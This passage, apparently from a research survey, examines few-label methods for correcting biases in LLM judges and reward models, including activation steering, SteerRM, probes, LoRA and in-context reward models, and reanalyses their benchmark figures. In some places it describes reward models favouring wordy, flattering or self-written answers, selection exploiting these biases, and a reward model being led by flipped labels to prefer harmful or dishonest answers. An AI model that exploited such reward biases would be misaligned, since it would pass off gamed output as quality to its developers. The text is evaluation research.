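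Chai and colleagues argue that a few counterexamples should be enough to correct a newly discovered bias. If wordy answers score too highly, a developer can collect some pairs in which the wordy answer loses, then recompute the averages and choose the heads again. They also suggest that a model's activations may contain a more accurate judgement than its verdict. Statistics give some reason for optimism too, because the bias in the example above is a single number, 0.5, and a few dozen pairs can show that it is too high, whereas they can't cover the many aspects of quality. But the correction also has to bring that number to zero without making it negative.

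### How PreferenceHack works

To test their claim, Chai and colleagues built PreferenceHack, a benchmark in which the worse answer always has a feature that judges tend to like. It has six splits, each with 80 labelled pairs for steering and 920 for testing. Three contain only text:

| Split | Source of the prompts | Better answer | Worse answer, from GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Reddit posts | A person's short summary | A repetitive summary of about five sentences |
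| Format | Conversations in HH-RLHF | The reply annotators chose | The reply they rejected, turned into an unhelpful list |
| Positivity | Instructions in the Alpaca collection | The original answer | A flattering rewrite without useful information |

The other three tests use pictures from SugarCrepe, which pairs each picture with a correct and an incorrect caption. GPT-4o-mini made the incorrect caption longer, more list-like or more flattering.

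The labels come from how the pairs were built, and no annotator compared the finished pairs. This matters most for the Length test. The main text of *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* describes the long answers as factually wrong, but the appendix shows that GPT-4o-mini was instructed to write a wordy summary with no new facts. The "worse" summary may therefore be accurate, and more complete than the short one. The judging prompt warns against being swayed by length, style or tone, but it also tells the judge to consider depth and level of detail. That could favour five sentences over one, so a judge that picks the longer summary may be reasonably following the prompt.

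In this split, the criterion of brevity is present in the 80 labels but not in the prompt. An unsteered judge told to prefer the more concise summary would be a useful baseline, but Chai and colleagues don't report one.

### Results on the six splits

| Model and method | Length | Format | Positivity | Image + length | Image + format | Image + positivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 3.91 | 48.04 | 92.39 | 22.35 | 55.78 | 87.65 |
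| **Qwen2.5-VL-7B** | | | | | | |
| Zero-shot judge | 1.41 | 41.63 | 88.70 | 18.75 | 48.30 | 82.15 |
| Eight examples in the prompt | 8.70 | 47.39 | 87.28 | 25.40 | 53.85 | 80.60 |
| Token probability, unsteered | 17.72 | 50.65 | 93.59 | 35.20 | 58.40 | 88.25 |
| Sparse attention vectors | 73.50 | 65.75 | 93.80 | 78.65 | 70.35 | 88.90 |
| Steered model | 78.37 | 68.26 | 96.74 | 84.25 | 75.50 | 91.80 |
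| **LLaVA-OneVision-7B** | | | | | | |
| Zero-shot judge | 14.46 | 44.89 | 59.24 | 28.30 | 51.20 | 54.75 |
| Eight examples in the prompt | 23.15 | 37.50 | 57.17 | 38.45 | 45.65 | 52.30 |
| Token probability, unsteered | 45.54 | 47.17 | 76.96 | 57.80 | 54.25 | 71.40 |
| Sparse attention vectors | 45.80 | 75.30 | 86.45 | 60.25 | 78.40 | 80.65 |
| Steered model | 49.24 | 79.89 | 90.11 | 65.70 | 83.45 | 85.25 |

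Qwen judged 13 of the 920 Length pairs correctly zero-shot and 721 with steering. GPT-4o, apparently without any labelled examples, got 36. Position bias can't explain Qwen's low zero-shot score, just as it can't explain LLaVA's 4.9% on PAIRS, so steering must have changed how Qwen responded to the summaries themselves.

LLaVA's result on the same split is much weaker. Its steered accuracy is 49.24%, half a standard error below chance, compared with 45.54% for unsteered token scoring. As with its 50.3% on RewardBench's harder chat pairs, this near-chance score could mean either that steering cancelled the model's incorrect preference or that it only strengthened a preference for one letter.

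The order of the two models reverses on Format, where steering raised LLaVA's accuracy by 35 points over the zero-shot judge and Qwen's by 27. On Positivity, Qwen without steering and GPT-4o each rejected about nine in ten of the flattering answers, and steering helped LLaVA more than Qwen. Steered Qwen beat GPT-4o on all six splits, and steered LLaVA beat it on four.

On Length, sparse attention vectors achieved 94% of the steered Qwen model's gain over the zero-shot judge, but they trailed steering by 2.5 to 5.6 points in all twelve comparisons. Both methods used the same 80 labels, so most of the improvement seems to come from the labels and a smaller part from steering.

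The image results need checking, so the text results are safer evidence. With 920 test pairs, an accuracy of 18.75% would mean 172.5 correct verdicts. All the image figures for the two open models are multiples of 0.05, which would fit a test set of 2,000 pairs. In every row of the table, accuracy on Positivity is four to seven points lower with images than without, a surprisingly steady difference between splits made from unrelated material. The sample code for PreferenceHack passes no images to the model, though Chai and colleagues may have used other code for these splits.

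### Learning the opposite bias

A rule that always picks the shorter summary would score close to 100% on Length. Reversing the zero-shot Qwen judge's verdicts, which would also work for LLaVA on PAIRS, would give up to 98.6%, 20 points more than steering. The length-only classifier that Mukherjee and Sitaram use for their surface-confound score would also be near its maximum on Length.

The 80 labels can't separate a judge that ignores length from one that dislikes it. Suppose the log-odds for the better answer are

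$$\Delta q + k\,\Delta\ell,$$

where Δ*q* is its lead in quality, Δℓ is its lead in length (negative if it is shorter), and *k* is the judge's weight on length. With a quality lead of 0.5 and a length difference of 2, the judge gives the better answer these probabilities:

| Weight on length, *k* | Better answer is shorter | Better answer is longer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (likes length) | 0.18 | 0.92 |
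| 0 (ignores length) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| −1 (dislikes length) | 0.92 | 0.18 |

Every label in the Length split belongs in the middle column. The head search rewards a high log-probability for the correct verdict, so it ranks overcorrecting (*k* = −1) above ignoring length (*k* = 0). If half the labels came from the last column, the judge that ignores length would rank first, with an average log-probability of −0.47, compared with −0.89 for either of the others.

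Replacing head outputs with constants removed a bias in the toy example with four heads, but it can also introduce one. A real model can have some heads that favour long answers and others that favour short ones. If the search overwrites only the first kind, the remaining heads leave the model with a preference for short answers.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) argues, drawing on earlier work, that limited preference data can't distinguish the true criterion from wrong ones that fit the same labels. Qwen's result shows that 80 labels can reverse its response to wordiness, which is useful to a developer whose language model has started padding its answers. But the reversal isn't evidence that Qwen judges summaries better, and a reward model that penalises length causes other problems. With a weight of −0.5 in the earlier best-of-16 example, the selected answers would be 0.79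 standard deviations shorter than average. Steered Qwen also scores well below the simple rule, so it may have learnt a mixture of the two criteria.

Length-balanced pairs would help to distinguish a preference for short summaries from a judgement of quality. Half the test could pair a complete five-sentence summary with a short one that contains a mistake, with accuracy reported separately for each half. A judge that had learnt to favour short summaries would do well on the original pairs and worse on the new ones.

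Chai and colleagues steered the model on each split with labels from that same split. Testing those labels on other biases would help too. If labels from Length also improved accuracy on Format, Positivity and RewardBench, it would be more plausible that the model's scores depend on content. The abstract of the July 2026 version of *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* claims robustness to "spurious reward signals" but gives no figures.

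Another control is to reverse the labels. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model trained to follow labelled examples in its prompt. When the labels were flipped, the model followed the reversed preference more closely with more examples, reaching up to 89% accuracy, even though this meant favouring harmful or dishonest answers. An Activation RM might follow reversed labels just as closely. Qwen starts at 89% on Positivity, so a developer could flip those 80 labels and see whether it comes to prefer empty flattery.

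### Steering a judge away from its own summaries

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote. In *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues tried to remove it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by steering. They sampled 1,000 news articles, had Llama and GPT-3.5 each write a one-sentence summary, and asked Llama which was better. They ran every comparison with the summaries in both orders and discarded those where the verdict changed. The reference verdict was the majority vote of Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which come from other model families.

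This gave three groups of verdicts. In the biased group, Llama chose its own summary and the reference judges chose GPT-3.5's. In the other two, Llama and the judges chose the same summary, Llama's in one group and GPT-3.5's in the other. A good intervention should change the biased verdicts and leave the others unchanged.

Barzdukas and colleagues made steering vectors in two ways and added them to the residual stream. The first kind was the average activation for unbiased verdicts minus the average for biased ones. For the second, they kept the model frozen and used 20 steps of gradient descent to find a vector that made the verdict for GPT-3.5's summary more likely. They built both kinds with an "unaware" prompt, which hid who wrote the summaries, and an "aware" prompt, which identified Llama's own summary. The aware prompt also included the instruction to "consider your own writing preferences",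 which is likely to encourage self-preference.

The table gives the share of verdicts that each of three interventions changed: the vectors, a warning in the prompt about the bias, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs.

| Intervention | Biased verdicts | Correct verdicts for GPT-3.5 | Correct verdicts for Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
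| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 88% | 100% |
| DPO | 49% | 8% | 11% |
| Optimised vector, aware | 23% | 83% | 78% |
| Difference of averages, aware | 97% | 20% | 93% |
| Optimised vector, unaware | 97% | 50% | 47% |
| Difference of averages, unaware | 97% | 23% | 87% |

Three of the four vectors changed 97% of the biased verdicts, but the two made from averages also changed 87% and 93% of the verdicts in which Llama had rightly chosen its own summary. They turned votes for Llama into votes for GPT-3.5 mostly regardless of which summary was better, replacing Llama's bias towards its own text with a bias against it. The optimised vector in the unaware setting changed fewer of those correct verdicts but reversed half of the correct ones for GPT-3.5. DPO corrected only half of the biased verdicts but left about nine in ten correct ones unchanged. Its training data covered all three groups, so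 it included examples of verdicts to keep.

The row for the prompt warning is strange, because a warning that changed every correct vote for Llama's summary should also have changed some of the biased votes for it. The last two figures in that row may instead be the shares of verdicts that stayed the same.

The vectors made from averages could produce much of this pattern just by making one reply more likely, whatever the input. With the aware prompt, Llama answers "Mine" or "Other", so a vector can shift votes away from Llama's own summary by making "Other" more likely. With the unaware prompt, it answers "1" or "2". In all three examples that Barzdukas and colleagues print, Llama's summary is number 1. If they tested steering only in that order, a vector that favoured "2" would reverse votes for Llama, whether or not they were correct, and leave most votes for GPT-3.5 unchanged. They identify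 order bias as a major confounding factor for this type of vector.

The number of biased verdicts was small. Human checkers reviewed 283 decisions by the reference judges and agreed with 80.2% of them overall. They agreed with 84.7% where Llama had rightly chosen its own summary, 90.5% where it had rightly chosen GPT-3.5's, and 43.8% in the biased group. If these three groups make up the 283, the biased group must have had between 31 and 62 pairs. The optimised vectors reversed many verdicts using only the fifth of that group in which Llama favoured itself most strongly, or about six to twelve pairs.

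The 43.8% also undermines the main result. Each comparison had two options, so the human checkers sided with Llama on the other 56% of the supposedly biased verdicts. If steering changed 97% of these verdicts regardless of what the checkers thought, Llama's agreement with them would fall from 56% to about 44%. With so few pairs, neither figure is clearly different from chance. The reference judges were least reliable on the verdicts that steering was meant to correct.

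Most of the same researchers later questioned how much self-preference there was to remove. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues took cases in which a judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced it with an equally wrong or inferior answer from another model. They define self-preference as the difference

$$P(\text{vote for own worse answer}) - P(\text{vote for another model's worse answer}),$$

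with the same question and the same better answer in both comparisons. A judge that is merely bad at a question will make both mistakes about equally often, and the difference will be near zero.

They applied this control to the set-ups of four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. By this measure, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own worse answers a 39.1% chance of winning, but only 6.8 points remained after subtraction. So some models do prefer their own answers, but most of the raw figure reflects poor judgement on hard questions.

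The same control would also work for the steering study. If a vector also reversed votes for a third model's worse summaries, it would be acting on something other than authorship.

### SteerRM and the cost of removing a format bias

A benchmark can expose overcorrection if it includes both pairs where a bias favors the better answer and pairs where it favors the worse one. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used such a benchmark to test SteerRM, a method for making trained reward models less sensitive to Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold type. SteerRM leaves the weights unchanged, but it starts from a finished reward model with a scalar head, whereas an Activation RM starts from an ordinary language model. SteerRM also needs no human preferences, because its examples are 500 answers that GPT-4.1 mini wrote in Markdown and then copied as plain text with the same wording.

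The method runs both versions of each answer through the reward model and a sparse autoencoder, the same tool that SparseRM uses. For each feature *j* in the autoencoder's dictionary, SteerRM computes how much more active the feature is in the Markdown version, takes the mean and variance of this difference over all pairs, and rescales both to lie between 0 and 1. The feature's score is

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\bar\mu_j}{\bar\sigma_j + \epsilon},$$

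where $\bar\mu_j$ is the rescaled mean, $\bar\sigma_j$ the rescaled variance and ε a small constant. A high score means that the feature responds to Markdown strongly and consistently. SteerRM keeps the ten highest-scoring features from the first ten layers. Whenever the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM sets these features to zero, turns the remaining features back into activations and passes them on to the next layer. The top candidates were mostly in layers 1 to 3, and one of them responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

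Sun and colleagues tested six reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B on RM-Bench, which presents the same content in different styles. In its Hard split, the wrong answer has the better formatting. In Easy, the right answer does, and in Normal the two match. They compared SteerRM with a simpler method that subtracts the average activation difference between Markdown and plain text at each chosen layer. These are the mean accuracies over the six models:

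| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| SteerRM | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |
| Subtracting the average difference | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 |

SteerRM gained 7.3 points on Hard but lost 5.1 on Easy and about one on Normal. Some loss on Easy is inevitable, because formatting had helped the reward model pick the right answer there. The loss on Normal is a better measure of damage, since formatting gives no clue in that split. The largest loss on Normal was 2.2 points. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 42 points to about 30, so most of the style bias remained. Averaged over the three splits, accuracy rose by less than half a point.

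Subtracting the average difference raised accuracy on Hard twice as much, so it would have looked like the better method in a test with only Hard pairs. With Skywork-Reward, one of the six models, it raised accuracy on Hard from 47.3% to 81.5% but lowered accuracy on Easy from 88.9% to 20.8%. The model then preferred plain text almost regardless of content, and its 54.0% accuracy on Normal shows that it had lost most of its ability to judge content. PreferenceHack has no counterpart to Easy or Normal, so it couldn't detect either failure in an Activation RM.

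SteerRM can overcorrect too. Sun and colleagues took the features they had found in Skywork-Reward and removed them from the other five models. With the Tulu 3 reward model, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal from 73.8% to 63.4%. The edited model was more accurate when the wrong answer had the nicer formatting than when the right answer had it. When they instead chose features using Tulu 3's own activations, Normal fell by only 0.2 points, but Hard rose by only 10.3 points. Developers would be wise to repeat the feature search for each reward model, even when the models share an architecture.

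The method also worked on a small Gemma-based reward model, which gained 5.7 points on Hard and lost 4.3 on Easy. Adding a few courteous phrases to the rejected answers lowered Skywork-Reward's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and SteerRM raised it to 66.0%. Only the rejected answers received the phrases, so a reward model that penalised politeness would also have done well.

Edits of this kind may be unable to correct some biases. Fein and colleagues divide reward-model failures into those that a linear intervention can correct and those it cannot. Their correction uses few labels and targets simple biases from spurious correlations. They report that it reduces these biases without making the rewards worse overall, and that it also works on data unlike the examples used to build it.

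## Comparison with fine-tuned reward models

A developer with a few hundred labels could use them to fine-tune the model instead, so steering and probing are worth choosing for their accuracy only if they beat fine-tuning on the same labels. The developer could also download a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons or more, and a method that uses few labels may not come close to its accuracy. The evidence is mixed on whether steering and probing beat fine-tuning with the same labels. There is less evidence comparing them with reward models trained on large datasets, but it mostly favours those reward models.

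### Steering and LoRA with 130 labels

LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows, $B$ has $r$ columns and α is a fixed scale. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model begins exactly as it was. Chai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with rank $r$ = 16, going through 130 examples three times. At that rank, a square matrix 4,096 wide gains 131,072 trainable weights. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers means training about 8.4 million weights, compared with a few hundred head probabilities in an Activation RM.

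These are the accuracies on RewardBench:

| Method | Safety | Chat | Harder chat | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot judge | 75.9 | 88.2 | 58.6 | 70.6 | 71.97 |
| LoRA | 77.5 | 92.4 | 59.4 | 72.4 | 73.56 |
| Activation RM | 78.0 | 94.7 | 57.1 | 78.9 | 77.24 |

Steering leads LoRA by 3.7 points, or about three standard errors if the only source of randomness is the choice of test pairs. Almost all of the lead comes from the reasoning section, since both methods get 75.4% right on the 1,164 pairs in the other three sections. Neither the LoRA model nor the zero-shot judge has an order-averaged result, so a change in letter preference could again explain part of the difference.

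The LoRA row also contains at least one error. Its printed average over the four sections is 73.51%, but the four accuracies average 75.44%. Weighting them by the number of test pairs gives 73.80%, not the printed 73.56%. None of the four LoRA accuracies corresponds to a whole number of correct pairs, although every accuracy in the zero-shot and steered rows does. Chai and colleagues may have averaged several LoRA runs, which would produce fractional counts but not the mismatched averages. With the corrected unweighted average, steering leads by 1.7 points instead of 3.7.

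The comparison uses only one recipe for fine-tuning, and the adapter may not have trained for long enough. Three passes over 130 examples are 390 forward and backward passes, which take about as much compute as 1,200 forward passes. The head search may have taken 19,200 forward passes, about 16 times as much compute on the same kind of data. Steering may also have had more labels. It used 130 for each section of the benchmark, so if Chai and colleagues trained one adapter on 130 examples for the whole benchmark, steering had four times as many.

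The paper describes the two methods as performing similarly, which is a fair reading. One lightly trained adapter did not beat steering on RewardBench. A different learning rate or more passes over the training data might have changed the result in either direction.

### Equal-label tests of probes and fine-tuning

Mukherjee and Sitaram gave LoRA and their layer probe the same 256 human labels. They used four judges and three benchmarks:

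| Method | LLMBar, adversarial | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own verdict | 0.437 | 0.547 | 0.667 | 0.550 |
| Layer probe | 0.774 | 0.537 | 0.592 | 0.634 |
| LoRA | 0.881 | 0.537 | 0.753 | 0.724 |

LoRA gained 17.4 points on average and the probe gained 8.4. The probe did best on LLMBar, where its gain was about three quarters of LoRA's. However, always choosing the shorter answer is correct for about 80% of LLMBar pairs, slightly more often than the probe. LoRA scored eight points higher than this length rule, so it must have learnt something besides length. That could be quality or another surface cue, since Mukherjee and Sitaram applied their controls for surface features only to the probes.

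On PKU-SafeRLHF, the probe made the judges 7.5 points worse according to the table in *Opening LLM Judges*, though the paper's text describes the probe as "flat" there. The last layer's verdict is one of the probe's inputs, so a probe with ideal weights could have copied it. Most likely, 256 noisy labels were too few to find good values for even a few dozen weights. Yet LoRA, which has far more weights, gained 8.6 points from the same labels. The number of trainable weights is therefore a poor guide to overfitting when training only slightly changes a model that already judges fairly well.

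PKU-SafeRLHF also has a low surface-confound score, so a developer following Mukherjee and Sitaram's rule of thumb would rightly not fit a probe to it. The labels still have some use, though, because LoRA benefited from them.

A stronger probe would probably have narrowed LoRA's lead. In the larger test with 50 judges, the residual-stream probe beat the layer probe by an average of four points on these three benchmarks. The same gain here would cut the lead from nine points to about five.

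The same 256 labels can also be unnecessary. In another comparison, with six judges and four benchmarks, the layer probe averaged 0.682 and the judge's plain verdict 0.568. A prompt that told the judge to ignore length and position reached 0.617 without any labels, order averaging reached 0.600, and a majority vote over five samples reached 0.581. The probe led all four by 17 to 21 points on RewardBench 2 and LLMBar, but trailed them by one to five points on JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena.

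### A full fine-tune that made the judge worse

Mukherjee and Sitaram also retrained every weight of Mistral-Small-24B, a general model, on 3,349 human labels. They used the same labels to fit the layer probe to the frozen model, then tested both on 590 other pairs, averaging over the two orders of each pair. The original judge's LLMBar accuracy below is calculated from its totals.

| Benchmark | Test pairs | Original judge | Full fine-tune | Layer probe |
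|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 225 | 0.787 | 0.818 | 0.893 |
| LLMBar | 47 | 0.511 | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| JudgeBench | 93 | 0.548 | 0.495 | 0.570 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 225 | 0.716 | 0.569 | 0.707 |
| All | 590 | 0.700 | 0.659 | 0.753 |

The probe judged 31 more pairs correctly than the original model, while the fine-tuned model judged 24 fewer correctly than the original. In a paired test, the probe's gain over the original was 4.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 8.3. Mukherjee and Sitaram didn't keep the fine-tuned model's individual judgments, so there is no paired test between it and the probe. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the probe's nine-point lead is about 3.5 standard errors.

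The fine-tuned model seems to have learnt little from its labels. A classifier that uses only answer length gets 96% of Mukherjee and Sitaram's RewardBench 2 pairs right, yet the fine-tuned model reached only 81.8% after training on pairs from that benchmark. It did learn to write its verdict in the expected format, which it always did after training, compared with 0.3% of the time for the original model. The training objective rewarded the model for reproducing the text of the verdict, so much of the early progress could have come from formatting.

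Most of the drop is on PKU-SafeRLHF, with 33 fewer correct verdicts. The labels are probably not the cause, because LoRA improved four other judges on that benchmark with just 256 of them. Mukherjee and Sitaram used their training software's default settings without searching for better ones, and they note that tuning the settings might avoid the drop. They do not claim that probes beat fine-tuning in general.

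The probe's gains also came mostly from RewardBench 2, which accounted for 24 of its 31 additional correct verdicts. On that benchmark, it could use the link between length and the labels. On JudgeBench and PKU-SafeRLHF combined, it judged the same number of pairs correctly as the original model.

### Why the results differ

Theory suggests that fine-tuning should catch up as labels accumulate. A probe can only recombine what the frozen layers compute, whereas fine-tuning can change the layers, but it has more to learn. Suppose a probe trained on *n* labels has an error rate of

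$$0.24 + \frac{3}{n}$$

and a fine-tuned model has one of

$$0.12 + \frac{25}{n}.$$

In this example with invented numbers, the fine-tuned reward model has a lower error rate than the probe only with more than about 183 labels. With 130 labels, the probe's error rate is 0.26 and the fine-tuned model's is 0.31. With 256 labels, the probe's is 0.25 and the fine-tuned model's is 0.22.

This pattern could explain why LoRA did poorly with 130 labels and well with 256, but then fine-tuning should have won easily with 3,349, and it lost. So the number of labels can't be the main explanation for all three results. The training recipe and the judge's room for improvement probably matter more. The judge that Chai and colleagues fine-tuned already got 72% of RewardBench pairs right before training. Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges started below chance on LLMBar because of a systematic preference that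 fine-tuning on 256 labels could reverse.

The three experiments also support different conclusions. The one with 130 labels suggests that steering is a reasonable choice when a developer has no time to adjust the settings for fine-tuning. The one with 256 labels is the best evidence that scarce data alone don't give a frozen model the advantage. The full fine-tune mainly shows the risk of relying on default settings, because a developer who never tested the original judge would not have noticed the drop in performance. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that Maiya and colleagues found that probes can match fine-tuned judges trained on the same data, which is consistent with neither approach being better in every case.

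None of these experiments compares a steered model with a carefully tuned adapter on the same labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram's appendix contains a "label-efficiency sweep", but it measures something else. It varies the number of answer pairs that a frozen judge labels for training a second model, and no fine-tuned judge takes part. With RewardBench 2 and a second model of three billion parameters, these were the accuracies:

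| Pairs labelled by the judge | Trained on verdicts | Trained on probe labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.880 | 0.903 | 0.023 |
| 256 | 0.900 | 0.929 | 0.029 |
| 512 | 0.923 | 0.951 | 0.029 |
| 1,024 | 0.923 | 0.940 | 0.017 |
| 1,387 | 0.923 | 0.934 | 0.011 |

The probe's labels help most when the second model has few pairs to learn from, though the differences are small. A rerun of the last configuration gave a difference of zero, so the trend is uncertain. The sweep does not measure how many human labels a fine-tuned judge needs to outperform a probe.

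To find that point, a developer would train steering, a residual-stream probe and LoRA on the same 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 pairs. Each method would need several random draws of labels and the same number of trial settings, with a separate set of pairs for choosing among the settings. Those pairs would have to count towards the label budget, because a developer with 130 labels who sets 50 aside for tuning has only 80 left for training. A comparison with default settings hides this handicap for fine-tuning.

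### Reward models trained on large datasets

The closest comparison between steering and a reward model trained on much more data is on image tasks. On Multimodal RewardBench, the steered Qwen model scored almost 14 points below R1-Reward, which started from the same language model, even though steering had labels from every category.

Published scores for text are harder to compare. A typical trained reward model is tested on all of RewardBench, scores each answer separately and uses no labels from the benchmark. The steered models were tested without the pairs used as labeled examples, had examples from each section and were probably given both answers at once. The examples should raise the steered models' scores. Giving them both answers at once could raise scores by allowing a direct comparison or lower them by introducing position bias.

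The trained reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, released in July 2025, scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2. That score isn't comparable to a pairwise accuracy of 77%, because the usual task on RewardBench 2 is to pick the best of four answers. If answer scores are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a judge that is right on 77% of pairs picks the best of four about 57% of the time. RewardBench 2 is also harder, so the steered Qwen model could score even lower.

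Training datasets for fine-tuned reward models have grown quickly. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* describes newer collections such as Skywork-V2 as approaching several million examples, which is tens of thousands of times as many labeled examples as an Activation RM uses. Such a dataset covers many topics and kinds of mistake, so a few dozen examples are unlikely to replace it for broad criteria like helpfulness or correct mathematics.

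Training specifically for judging also helps where general judges are weakest. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared 50 judges, six of them purpose-built. When they ranked the judges by their plain verdicts, the purpose-built Skywork-Critic-8B came first on RewardBench 2 and on the adversarial LLMBar pairs, and general models came first on the other six benchmarks. When they ranked the judges by probe accuracy instead, Mistral-Small-24B came first on LLMBar, while Skywork-Critic stayed first on RewardBench 2. A frozen general model can therefore outrank a specialised judge when it has labels from the right benchmark, although Mistral was three times the size of Skywork-Critic and could learn a length shortcut from its labels.

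A developer can also combine the two approaches by reading the activations of a trained reward model. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that readings from the best middle layer of scalar reward models had a rank correlation with human labels of about 0.36, compared with 0.06 for the models' own scores. Picking the best of many layers exaggerates the gain somewhat, and the 0.06 correlation suggests that the pairs were unusually difficult. Still, a few labels may correct a trained reward model's final score with less effort than further training.

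### Training a reward model to use examples

An ordinary reward model's criterion is fixed once training ends. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* proposes variational in-context reward modelling (ICRM), which trains a model to take its criterion from labelled examples in the prompt. Each example contains a request, the chosen answer and the rejected one. A new request and a single answer to score follow the examples. A developer can change the criterion by changing the examples, without changing the weights.

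Training starts from a pretrained base model, either Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.2-3B, and can change all of its weights, whereas an Activation RM keeps them frozen. The training data is the Skywork-Preferences-v0.2 collection, and each comparison comes with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 other pairs from the collection as examples. The scale is conventional, with one pass through the data in 512 updates of 128 comparisons each, or about 65,500 comparisons in total.

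ICRM has two outputs instead of the usual single score: a utility *u* and a confidence *s*. For a chosen answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, the probability of the human choice is

$$\mu = \sigma(u_w-u_l),$$

exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. The confidences determine a second number,

$$\tau = \log(1+e^{s_w}) + \log(1+e^{s_l}) + 1,$$

which expresses how much evidence the model has. Together they define a Beta distribution, a distribution over probabilities between 0 and 1, with parameters μτ and (1 − μ)τ. Its average is μ, and a larger τ concentrates it more tightly around that average.

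The loss rewards the model for giving the human choice a high probability and adds a penalty for moving away from the uniform distribution, in which every probability is equally likely. With *N* examples in the prompt, the weight of the penalty is λ/*N*, so the model may be more confident when it has more examples. For a single comparison, the loss is lowest at

$$\mu^* = \frac{1+N/\lambda}{2+N/\lambda},\qquad \tau^* = 2+\frac{N}{\lambda}.$$

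With λ = 0.1 and one example, the best μ is 11/12, or 0.917, which corresponds to a utility gap of 2.4. With eight examples, the best μ rises to 0.988 and the gap to 4.4. The Bradley-Terry loss has no finite optimum, because a larger gap always lowers it. Having a finite optimum should discourage extreme scores, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores are right, so a system that selects answers by them can still exploit a bias in the examples.

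The main accuracy test used RM-Bench, with examples from the same domain as the test pairs. The table compares it with Skywork-Reward, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B that learnt from the same preference data, and with a post-trained Qwen3-4B as an LLM judge:

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Chat | Safety | Code | Mathematics | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B judge | 0 | 69.2 | 90.9 | 54.3 | 67.6 | 70.3 |
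| Skywork-Reward | 0 | 69.3 | 96.0 | 53.2 | 62.1 | 70.2 |
| ICRM | 1 | 48.2 | 85.6 | 50.2 | 58.0 | 60.5 |
| ICRM | 8 | 66.6 | 91.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 67.6 |
| ICRM | 64 | 70.1 | 95.4 | 55.4 | 62.1 | 70.8 |

With 64 examples, ICRM is about as accurate as Skywork-Reward, which needs none. ICRM's lead of 0.6 points is smaller than its standard deviation of 1.0 over four runs. The rise from 60.5 with one example to 70.8 with 64 is large, but the one-example result is a weak baseline because ICRM always had examples during training and a single example describes any domain poorly. The prompted Qwen judge does as well as both trained models, so preference training doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on every benchmark.

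Adding examples to an ordinary reward model's prompt doesn't help. With 64 examples, Skywork-Reward's accuracy fell from 70.2% to 67.8%, and the accuracy of GRM, another trained model, fell from 68.2% to 64.9%. A model apparently has to be trained on prompts that contain examples before it can use them, at least at this size.

The main advantage of ICRM is that changing its examples can change its preferences. It followed reversed labels in the earlier test, and it can also balance conflicting aims. RM-Bench's safety section contains harmless requests that a model should answer and harmful ones that it should refuse. Raising the share of examples with harmless requests made ICRM more accurate on harmless requests and less accurate on harmful ones. A developer could use this to adjust how cautious a reward model is without retraining it.

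ICRM can also roughly match the mix of preferences in its examples. In a test on moral dilemmas, a fraction *r* of the example labels was reversed, and an ideal model would follow the reversed preference in the same fraction of new pairs. ICRM's average error was 9.9 percentage points with eight examples and 7.6 with 64. A separate comparison on PKU-SafeRLHF suggests that this ability depends on the penalty in the loss. With 32 examples, the average error was 26 points for an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, 25 for the new loss without the penalty and 10 with it.

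Following the mixture of labels makes sense when people disagree, but not when some labels are mistakes. If 20% of the examples are mislabeled by accident, a developer wants the model to ignore them, but a perfectly calibrated ICRM would repeat the error on 20% of new pairs. You can't tell from the labels alone whether they reflect a minority view or carelessness. A reward model that copies the proportions can't also have the robustness to noisy examples that Chai and colleagues claim for Activation RMs.

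No published test compares ICRM and an Activation RM on the same pairs. ICRM must be trained on tens of thousands of comparisons before it can be applied to its first new criterion, so it suits an organisation that will reuse the model for many criteria. An Activation RM skips this training but depends on the judgement the language model already has.

### Costs

Comparing resource use requires separating the resources needed once from those needed for each new criterion. The table's storage figures for the Activation RM and LoRA assume 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 16 bits per number. The LoRA figure also assumes rank 16 on two square matrices per layer. The figures for probes and full fine-tuning come from Mukherjee and Sitaram and apply to Mistral-Small-24B at 32 bits.

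| Method | Labels per criterion | Training | Storage per criterion | Inference for one pair | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | About 8 | None | A few pages of text | One pass over a long prompt | Text input and output |
| Activation RM | 12–130 | Probably about 19,200 forward passes | 0.25 MB | One pass, or two with order averaging | Read and overwrite activations |
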